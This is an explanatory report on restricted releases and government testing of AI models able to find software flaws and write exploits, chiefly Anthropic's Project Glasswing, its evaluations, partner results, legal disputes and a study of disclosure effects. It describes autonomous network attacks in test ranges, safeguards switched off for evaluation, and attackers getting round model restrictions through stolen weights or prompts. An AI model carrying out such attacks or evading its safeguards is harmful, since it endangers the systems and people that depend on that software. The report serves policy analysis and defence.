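# Restricted releases and government review of cyber-capable AI models

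## How software flaws are found and fixed, and what the two controls are

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, for example to read private data or take over a machine. Until recently, finding a serious one took a skilled person days or weeks. In 2026, AI models became able to do much of this work on their own and to write exploits, which are working programs that use a vulnerability to attack a system. Developers and governments responded with two controls. In a restricted release, a developer makes a model available only to selected users, or opens its cyber capabilities only to users it has verified. In a pre-release review, a government body tests a model before its wider release, either because the developer agreed or because a rule requires it.

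Both controls provide extra time. How useful that time is depends on how long people need to repair a flaw after someone finds it, and on who knows about the flaw in the meantime.

### From discovery to an installed fix

Researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software mostly follow coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately to the software's maintainer and publish it once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. Mosk (2026) describes the routine in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*. The finder contacts the vendor either directly, through a bug bounty (a programme that pays for valid reports), or through a coordinator, and commonly allows 90 days for a fix. Meanwhile, an authorised organisation, often the vendor, reserves an entry in CVE, the public numbering system for disclosed vulnerabilities. It publishes the entry when the flaw becomes public.

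An invented example shows the steps. Libpane is a small open-source library that opens image files. Two volunteers maintain it, and thousands of programs contain it, including a hospital's appointment system.

| Date | Step | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 March | Discovery | A researcher notices that libpane never checks the width stated at the start of an image file. A false width makes the library write past the end of the memory set aside for the picture. |
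| 4 March | Validation | She builds a file that crashes libpane every time, and satisfies herself that a more careful file could run an attacker's commands. |
| 5 March | Private report | She writes to the maintainers and sets a deadline of 90 days, 3 June. They reproduce the crash on 16 March and obtain a CVE number. |
| 20 April | Fix | The maintainers add the missing check. They warn the Linux distributions that ship libpane, which agree to keep quiet until 11 May. |
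| 11 May | Publication | The corrected version, a security notice and the CVE entry come out together. |
| 15 June | Installation | The hospital installs an update of its appointment system that contains the corrected library. |

The flaw was under embargo for 67 days, from 5 March to 11 May. An embargo is the period in which those who know of a flaw agree to keep it secret. The hospital then ran the faulty version for another 35 days, which were more dangerous because anyone could compare the old and new source code and see one added line that checks the width of an image. From that line, a competent programmer could work out what sort of file would exploit the flaw.

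Finding a flaw from its published correction is easy with real software. In April 2026 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic mentioned in a video that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let anybody crash a server by sending it a little data. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) describes looking for the flaw. He found a correction dated 25 March on OpenBSD's public list, followed it to the source code and found the new line among code from the 1990s. An attacker could do the same and then look for servers without the correction.

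Maintainers publicize the flaws they fix, even though attacks may follow, because users who hear of no danger put off updating. Mosk cites earlier research in which attacks on a flaw grew by several orders of magnitude after publication. Most flaws never draw such attacks, and in his own data, attackers exploited about 1% within two months. It is hard to know which flaws those will be, so many defenders start with a public catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure, keeps the catalogue.

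Sometimes attackers are already using a vulnerability when it becomes public. Such a flaw is called a zero-day, and attackers already know about it, so the embargo protects nobody. Mosk cites a finding that zero-days remain unfixed for a median of 9 days, and an average of 34, after someone detects the attack.

### The head start

A model that could find the libpane flaw for the researcher could also find it for a thief. Given a program and a short instruction, Mythos Preview reads the code, guesses where it might fail, tests those guesses and returns a report with a working exploit. Maintainers want the exploit as proof that the report is real, but it also gives an attacker most of what they need.

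After validating a flaw, a researcher still has to report it, wait for a fix and hope that thousands of users install it, while an attacker needs only one machine that has not been updated. Easier discovery therefore helps attackers at once, but helps defenders only as fast as people can complete the remaining steps. Software maintainers were already under strain from this work in the spring of 2026. Willison quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a maintainer of the Linux kernel, as saying that AI-written reports had gone from obvious rubbish to real findings within about a month, and Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, as saying that he spent hours a day reading them.

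Defenders have one large advantage, because a single fix closes the flaw for everyone who installs it. If they search first, they can remove flaws that no attacker has yet found. The head start, meaning the time between defenders' access to a capability and attackers' access to a comparable one, is therefore important. Anthropic gave this as its reason for Project Glasswing, under which selected organisations received Mythos Preview before anyone else. "It will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", the company wrote.

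The best available measure of this head start is how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, lag behind closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests AI models, measured this lag in 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed on cyber tasks like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the seven-month figure rests on a few simulated networks, and UK AISI treats it as the weaker evidence.

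The lag is only a rough estimate of the head start, and probably too long, because an attacker who steals a closed model or uses prompts to get around its restrictions does not have to wait for an open one. Even a full four months is tight. The libpane flaw took 105 days from discovery to the hospital's update, which would leave about two weeks to spare, but only if somebody found the flaw on the first day and the maintainers had no other work.

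Some developers allow much less time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai judged its GLM-5.3 so good at exploiting flaws that it held back the model's weights for two weeks and let selected security partners use it first. Two weeks after the libpane flaw was discovered, libpane's maintainers had only just reproduced the crash.

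### What the tests of 2026 measured

UK AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, completing it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10.

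With only ten attempts, a difference of one run means very little. UK AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10, the figure given in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The move from no completions to several is stronger evidence of improvement, and it agrees with UK AISI's separate series on shorter tasks. That series estimates the length of task, measured in expert working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend as well.

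The Last Ones measures whether a model can carry out a long series of attack steps after someone has let it into the network. The builders planted a route for the model to find. There were no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks.

ExploitBench, a test developed at Carnegie Mellon University, comes closer to the conditions of the hospital's 35 days. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives both a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Sixteen flags mark its progress, from reproducing a crash to running commands of the attacker's choice. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body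 that tests AI models, ran its own version. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview captured 57.2% of the flags, GPT-5.5 40.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 38.1% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. CAISI switched off the filters that the American models have in public use, so a member of the public would have got less out of those models than the scores indicate.

The ranking looks solid, but the size of the gap is less certain. ExploitBench's team, allowing occasional hints, scored Mythos Preview at 9.90 out of 16 (62%) and GPT-5.5 at 5.51 (34%). The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* adds that the Mythos runs cost about twelve times as much, so a bigger budget for GPT-5.5 might have narrowed the gap. The benchmark also doesn't test whether models can find new flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google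 Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* reports that David Brumley of Bugcrowd, the security firm that launched ExploitBench with the university, warned against extrapolating from a browser to other software, such as a web application.

Later models went further. In July a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) counted four publicly released closed models that had finished The Last Ones, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished in one of ten. Moonshot planned to publish its weights by 27 July, less than four months after Mythos Preview was announced, though Kimi K3 had a lower success rate and achieved no full takeover on any of the ExploitBench flaws. In September the testing firm Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded 39% of the time on the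 hard challenges, compared with 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

On 1 December, results came from Zero Energy, a tougher network that UK AISI had built with stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, a figure from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

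This answers the objection that the model in The Last Ones merely followed a trail laid for it. It does not answer the other objection, because Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. UK AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards and one of the Windows defences. A mistake in the router's settings let the models directly reach internal services that they should have had to break into the network to reach. It is unclear how much this helped, and UK AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside it.

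Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on computer security, saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks outside the laboratory from September 2026. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the weaknesses were not new, but the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. That suggests the weak step is installing fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC now tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, whereas the libpane hospital took five weeks.

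### What each control can prevent

Restricted release keeps a particular model away from attackers for as long as the developer guards its weights and chooses its users well. Project Glasswing was the strict form. Anthropic and OpenAI also both use a milder form, in which the public gets a version that restricts high-risk cyber work and vetted security professionals get one with fewer restrictions.

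The milder form depends on safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. Safeguards work poorly for exploits because a defender's request for one can look exactly like an attacker's. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks. If a model's weights are open, anyone who runs it on their own machines can remove its safeguards. A developer also can't recall weights once people have copied them, or stop a rival from publishing an equally strong model. And restricting a model doesn't by itself give libpane's maintainers more working hours to fix flaws.

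Pre-release review is useful mainly for what a government learns from it. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to find flaws; according to Mosk, the ability came with better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. A model's intended purpose does not reveal such an ability, so someone has to test for it. Testing before release lets officials warn the operators of critical systems, check whether the safeguards work and, where they have the legal power, delay the release. Executive Order 14409 is the main US attempt to organise such tests.

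A review covers the version the testers had, with the budget they gave it. Mythos Preview went from 3 completions in ten attempts to 6 between two checkpoints, and UK AISI expected still better results from longer runs. A review also reaches only developers who cooperate or fall under the reviewing government's law. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading weights that were already public. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 four days before the planned release of its weights. They reported that its safeguards had not prevented attempts at exploit development, but neither body had authority to hold the release back.

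Government agencies differ in what they can do with a test result. CAISI and UK AISI measure models but do not repair software. CISA can urge operators to patch their systems and can order civilian federal agencies to do so. The US National Security Agency (NSA) defends government systems, which gives it a reason to want flaws fixed, but it also gathers foreign intelligence, which gives it a reason to want them kept secret.

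## Project Glasswing: a laboratory chooses who gets the model first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Instead, it gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that defenders would have a head start. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) described the restricted release as a departure from how companies had released their strongest closed models.

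Anthropic had already exposed a draft post about the model through a misconfigured website. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the draft's warning of a coming wave of models that would exploit flaws far faster than defenders could respond.

### Who received the model, and for what

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), listed twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself. The other eleven were the technology companies Apple, Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them. Maintainers of open-source software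 could apply through an existing programme, Claude for Open Source, but the announcement gave companies no similar way to apply.

Partners could scan their own software and open-source software. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in source code, test compiled programs without seeing the source, secure the computers on their networks, and run penetration tests, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission.

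Anthropic promised partners up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) fed into the model and $125 per million it produced. The company also gave $4 million in cash: $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two open-source security projects, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. It therefore set aside up to 25 times as much for running the model as for the open-source groups that would have to deal with the results. This ratio somewhat overstates the imbalance, because partners can also use credits to write fixes, and the credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value.

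As evidence of the model's abilities, Anthropic described a few flaws that maintainers had already fixed. One had been in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to play video, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model had also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's account into full control of the machine. Anthropic reported thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, meaning flaws unknown to the software's makers, whether or not attackers were using them. For many of the unfixed flaws, it published cryptographic hashes, which work like fingerprints of a text. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check them against the hashes to confirm that the company had them in April.

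### The results of 22 May

Anthropic published its first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) six weeks after the launch. By then, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic did not give a total for how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

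It gave much more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws there and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. The table tracks those 6,202.

| Stage on 22 May | Flaws rated high or critical |
| --- | --- |
| Flagged by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Found to be real and as serious as the model had estimated | 1,094 |
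| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |
| Fixed, with a public security notice | 65 |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking, and Anthropic did the rest. About 91% of the reported flaws they checked were real, but the model had rated many of them too severely, and only 62% kept their high or critical rating. Anthropic used the 62% rate to project that the scan would yield nearly 3,900 confirmed serious flaws. The projection assumes that the unchecked flaws resemble the checked ones. If the checkers started with the most convincing reports, the true number is lower.

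The 530 reports include some that nobody had checked. Some maintainers asked for the raw findings, and Anthropic sent them 1,129, of which the model had rated 175 high or critical.

### Why repairs fell behind

Mythos Preview sped up the discovery of flaws but left the later steps largely unchanged. Anthropic or an outside firm still had to reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already existed and write a detailed report before the maintainers could start on a fix. Anthropic said that several maintainers were badly short of time and that some had asked it to slow down.

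A fix for a high or critical flaw took two weeks on average. The projected 3,900 confirmed flaws, spread over about 1,000 projects, come to roughly four per project. If libpane's two volunteers received four and fixed them one at a time, they would need eight weeks before starting on the less serious reports. The true average is probably longer than two weeks, because the slowest repairs had not yet finished when Anthropic calculated it.

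But maintainers caused only part of the delay, because most of the backlog was still with Anthropic. On 22 May, people had not yet checked about 4,450 of the 6,202 suspected flaws, and Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed ones. The company therefore held a large stock of probable flaws that the people able to fix them didn't know about, and which would have been valuable to anyone who broke into its systems.

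Anthropic offered three explanations for the low number of fixes. The 90-day period it allows maintainers had mostly not run out, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the model was adding work for maintainers who already had too much. The first two suggest that the count would improve with time, but the third problem would get worse as the scan went on.

Companies can move faster when they repair their own code, because they don't have to persuade an outside maintainer or arrange an embargo. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic did not say how serious those flaws were, so the comparison with the 75 open-source fixes is rough. Even so, it suggests that a somewhat weaker model can do more for security than the best model if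 its users have the authority to change the code and the best model's users do not.

Other security groups were worried about the pace of repair. CyberScoop cites a joint report in which the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP concluded that organisations would probably be "overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI.

### Which results others have checked

Anthropic reached the total of 10,000 by adding up what its partners reported, and outsiders cannot audit it while most of the flaws remain secret. Mozilla's result is more reliable, because Mozilla has to repair Firefox and so had a good reason not to count false alarms. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of the browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

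UK AISI's tests independently support the claim that the model was unusually capable, although they used simulated networks. ExploitBench supports it too, but Anthropic helped fund or otherwise support the development of that benchmark and a similar one, ExploitGym. The outside firms that checked the open-source findings were also working with Anthropic. Anthropic's involvement doesn't make the results false, but few of the measurements were made without it.

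Willison quotes Anthropic's own experiment on writing exploits for flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. If those figures are roughly right, the capability was new enough to justify some caution about who received the model.

### A supplier that the Pentagon had blacklisted

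When Glasswing began, the US government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, four days after announcing it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

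Several civilian agencies still wanted Mythos Preview, and by mid-April they had asked the White House budget office whether they could use it, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) reports that two weeks later the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies work around the designation. The Pentagon also treated the model as a special case. In May its technology chief, Emil Michael, called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

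The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describes the two rulings. In August a federal court in California struck down the designation made under a military procurement statute, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. In September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The Pentagon may therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work. Other agencies can still buy it, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

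The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and could change the model so that it failed at tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. It held that the law applies to what a company does, regardless of its reasons. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers.

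This reasoning could apply well beyond weapons. A restricted release requires the developer to control what its model will do and for whom, and the majority treated that kind of control as a danger. The case concerned limits on military use, so the decision does not forbid cyber safeguards. But 17 former national security officials, in a brief described by MeriTalk, warned that developers would hesitate to build in any safeguard that might displease the Pentagon. They also cited the Pentagon's continuing interest in Mythos as an example of what the government loses by shutting the company out.

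On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has overturned panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). On 20 November, Michael repeated on television that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. As of early December, the designation remains in force and the government's filing is the latest known step in the case.

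### From 50 partners to 200

In late April Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to around 120, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The White House opposed the plan, an official confirmed to Lowenkron and Anderson in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives the reasons as security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic denied the shortage. A spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing new members with the government.

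The security concern may have had some basis. AllMind's *Anthropic Plan to Expand Mythos Access Is Opposed by White House* relays a Bloomberg report that unauthorised users had already gained access to the model. This account is second-hand and gives no evidence that those users attacked anyone. Still, each new partner adds employees, contractors and passwords, any of which could let an outsider in.

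On 2 June Anthropic went ahead with an expansion twice as large as the one officials had opposed. It announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which would have to meet its security requirements before receiving the model. The announcement did not include those requirements. The new group included suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, as well as companies and nonprofits whose code many other organisations use. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

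The announcement mentioned several weeks of close collaboration with the US government and others, but did not explain how the objection had been resolved. Officials may have checked the list, asked for stricter security or dropped the objection. The government had gained some influence over a private company's choice of customers before it had any public procedure for using that influence. President Trump signed an executive order on AI security a few hours after the announcement, according to CyberScoop.

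Anthropic again left most members unnamed. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* lists Okta, Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, as reported participants. But according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*, ENISA's terms of access were apparently still under negotiation.

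### The objection to private selection

Anthropic decided whose software would be searched for vulnerabilities first, though nobody had elected or appointed it to do so. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview. Those left out had to wait, with no published ranking and no way to appeal. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, could use the model before many of their competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were partners and also sold access to the model through their cloud services.

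Anthropic has a commercial interest as well. Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world's software, and Anthropic's mythology* points to the premium price and compares the launch with that of GPT-2, a text generator. In February 2019 OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but it had fully released the model by November. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was OpenAI's vice president of research at the time. The Decoder adds that Anthropic publicises the threat and also sells protection against it through Claude Security.

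The comparison with GPT-2 is weaker than it looks, because maintainers have fixed real flaws that Mythos Preview found, and a government institute has measured its ability to attack networks. Willison also thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was a good way to attract attention, but he judged the danger credible and thought the delay was reasonable because it gave trusted teams more time. He would have liked OpenAI to take part.

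Anthropic's main reply is that the partners' fixes also reach organisations that never had the model, and so protect many more people than the partners themselves. A general release would have given the model to attackers as well, and by Anthropic's account no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. The company also presented its role as temporary. In April it suggested that an independent body of government and industry members might eventually take over such projects, and in June it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools.

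The first part of this reply is persuasive for shared software such as browsers and operating systems, but much less so for a bank's internal systems, where a fix mostly protects that bank and its customers. Ranking organisations by how many people an attack could reach also favours big suppliers over the maker of a specialised product that a few hospitals cannot do without. Given the risk of a general release, somebody had to choose who got the model, and Anthropic knew the model best. That is a reason for Anthropic to choose in the first weeks, but it doesn't explain why the criteria and most of the membership had to stay private for months.

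### The programme since June

On 9 June Anthropic introduced two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strict cyber safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went to trusted users. An export-control order soon suspended access to both. By late August Anthropic was again widening access to Mythos 5 through security companies' products and its own Claude Security, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

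Anthropic also put more money into repair. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a $35 million fund, again in credits, for organisations that help open-source maintainers. The fund favours work on fixing current flaws, automating repairs and making software resistant to whole classes of attack. By November, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page also listed a scanning service for open-source projects that ask for it. Maintainers who opt in can expect reports, but someone still has to write and test the fixes.

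Project Glasswing ended as a separate programme on 6 October, when Anthropic merged it with a scheme that had given vetted security professionals less restricted versions of its Opus and Sonnet models (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The combined programme has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1. Before the merger, only some verified US organisations could use that model, according to a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026).

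Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested the tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each, under the safeguards that apply to different users.

| Access | Who can get it | Main permitted work | Result in 50 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Anyone | Reviewing code, fixing known flaws, searching one's own source code | Safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt |
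| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Safeguards blocked 46 at some point; 4 succeeded |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks | No blocks; 34 succeeded |

The third tier, Specialized Access, is for a small group of organisations that test systems such as power grids, aircraft controls and transfers between banks, and it now includes existing Glasswing members. When tested without safeguards to represent this tier, the model succeeded 67.6% of the time, nearly the same as the 68% under Red Team Access, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). For most offensive work, protection at the upper tiers therefore depends on checking who the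 users are and monitoring what they do. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data for monitoring, with some exceptions, and Defense Access users have until 15 December to adopt phishing-resistant logins.

The October rules partly address the objection to private selection. Organisations can now see what each tier requires and apply for it, and individual researchers can get Defense Access. But Anthropic still decides who gets access, and it and the US government jointly review each applicant for Specialized Access. A power company outside the United States that wants the least restricted version therefore needs approval from an American company and, in practice, probably from the American government too.

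Anthropic published new totals at the same time. Partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. Over 33,000 of these were high or critical in severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that more than 9,300 fixes have been released so far, about 7% of the total. The true share could be higher, since partners counted in different ways and some fixes never get a public notice.

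The partners' figures come from 33 reports. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic expects the full number to be at least five times higher. The programme has about 200 partners, so this estimate roughly matches the assumption that partners that did not report found as much as those that did. They may well have found less, because a partner with impressive results has more reason to report them. DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes? Not So Much* (2026) reported in November that independent research had also questioned the programme's record on fixing flaws.

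That same month, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to paying customers and kept a less restricted version, Mythos 5.2, for vetted groups (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*). Eight months after Glasswing launched, the public could use a newer generation of the model Anthropic had first held back, but with most of its cyber abilities blocked.

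## What early access did to disclosures and attacks: a study of Project Glasswing

Anthropic's totals show that its partners found many flaws, but not how many they would have found without Mythos Preview or whether attackers were worse off. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, tried to answer both questions from public records in a study published in November 2026. He used all 176,384 CVE entries published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 flaws in Chinese products that appear only in China's national database. For each flaw he identified, where possible, whose product it affected, who found it, and when anyone first reported an attack that used it.

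The study measures the effect of restricted release by comparing firms that had access to the model with firms that did not. It provides no evidence about government review because it does not compare models that a government tested with models that no government tested.

### How the comparison works

Mosk used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a treated group (here, firms with access) with the change in an untreated group over the same months. Comparing only the partners' disclosures before and after April would not have separated the model's effect from everything else that changed in 2026.

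| | Flaws published per month before launch | After launch | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm with access | 20 | 50 | 2.5 times |
| Excluded firm | 4 | 5 | 1.25 times |

The number of flaws published each month grew by a factor of 2.5 at the firm with access and 1.25 at the firm without it, so the estimated effect of access was to double the number (2.5 ÷ 1.25 = 2). By this estimate, the firm with access would have published 25 flaws a month without the model, instead of 50.

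This comparison assumes that, without early access, both firms' disclosures would have grown at the same rate. If a regulator had made the excluded firm withhold one of its five flaws, that firm's disclosures would not have grown, and access would have appeared to multiply the other firm's disclosures by 2.5.

The study's treated firms are the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, among them Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. Anthropic had barred majority Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could join Glasswing. Mosk also ran a version that adds nine Russian firms, which Anthropic bars too. Those firms published only ten flaws in the period, and adding them did not change the result. The main window runs from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either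 side of the launch.

A second comparison uses 26 large firms from outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. They resemble the partners more closely, and Chinese disclosure law does not bind them. But some may have received the model when Anthropic expanded the programme in June, so Mosk ends this comparison in May, only two months after the launch. Anthropic also never named the 40 or more other organisations that got access in April, and if any of the 26 were among them, the measured effect is too small.

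### How much disclosures rose

The partners' disclosures rose by about 119% relative to the Chinese firms' (0.784 on a logarithmic scale), with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 229%. The partners averaged 29 published flaws a month before the launch, and a firm at that average would publish about 36 more each month.

The figure of 36 is not a count of what Mythos Preview found. The partners' actual average rose much further, to about 116 a month, mostly because of the largest firms. Google's disclosures rose from 70 a month before the launch to 671 a month from June onwards, and Microsoft's from 100 to 592, while the Linux Foundation's barely changed and JPMorganChase published nothing throughout the period. The main estimate gives each firm the same weight, but Mosk also used a method that gives the big publishers more influence, and estimated that disclosures more than tripled.

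The comparison with large non-Chinese firms gives a much smaller increase, about 40%. The paper's standard error implies a range from a 5% fall to a 107% rise, although a different test, designed for small numbers of treated firms, gives the result somewhat stronger support. Timing explains part of the gap between 40% and 119%, since the effect measured against the Chinese firms was also modest in April and May and largest after June.

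That timing casts doubt on the larger estimate, because by the summer the partners were no longer the only firms whose disclosures had surged. Oracle, one of the 26, published 28 flaws per month before the launch, 67 per month in April and May, and 719 per month from June to September. It may have joined Glasswing in June or used another company's model, but the public record does not show which. It seems safe to say that access raised disclosures, but it is much less clear whether it raised them by half or tripled them.

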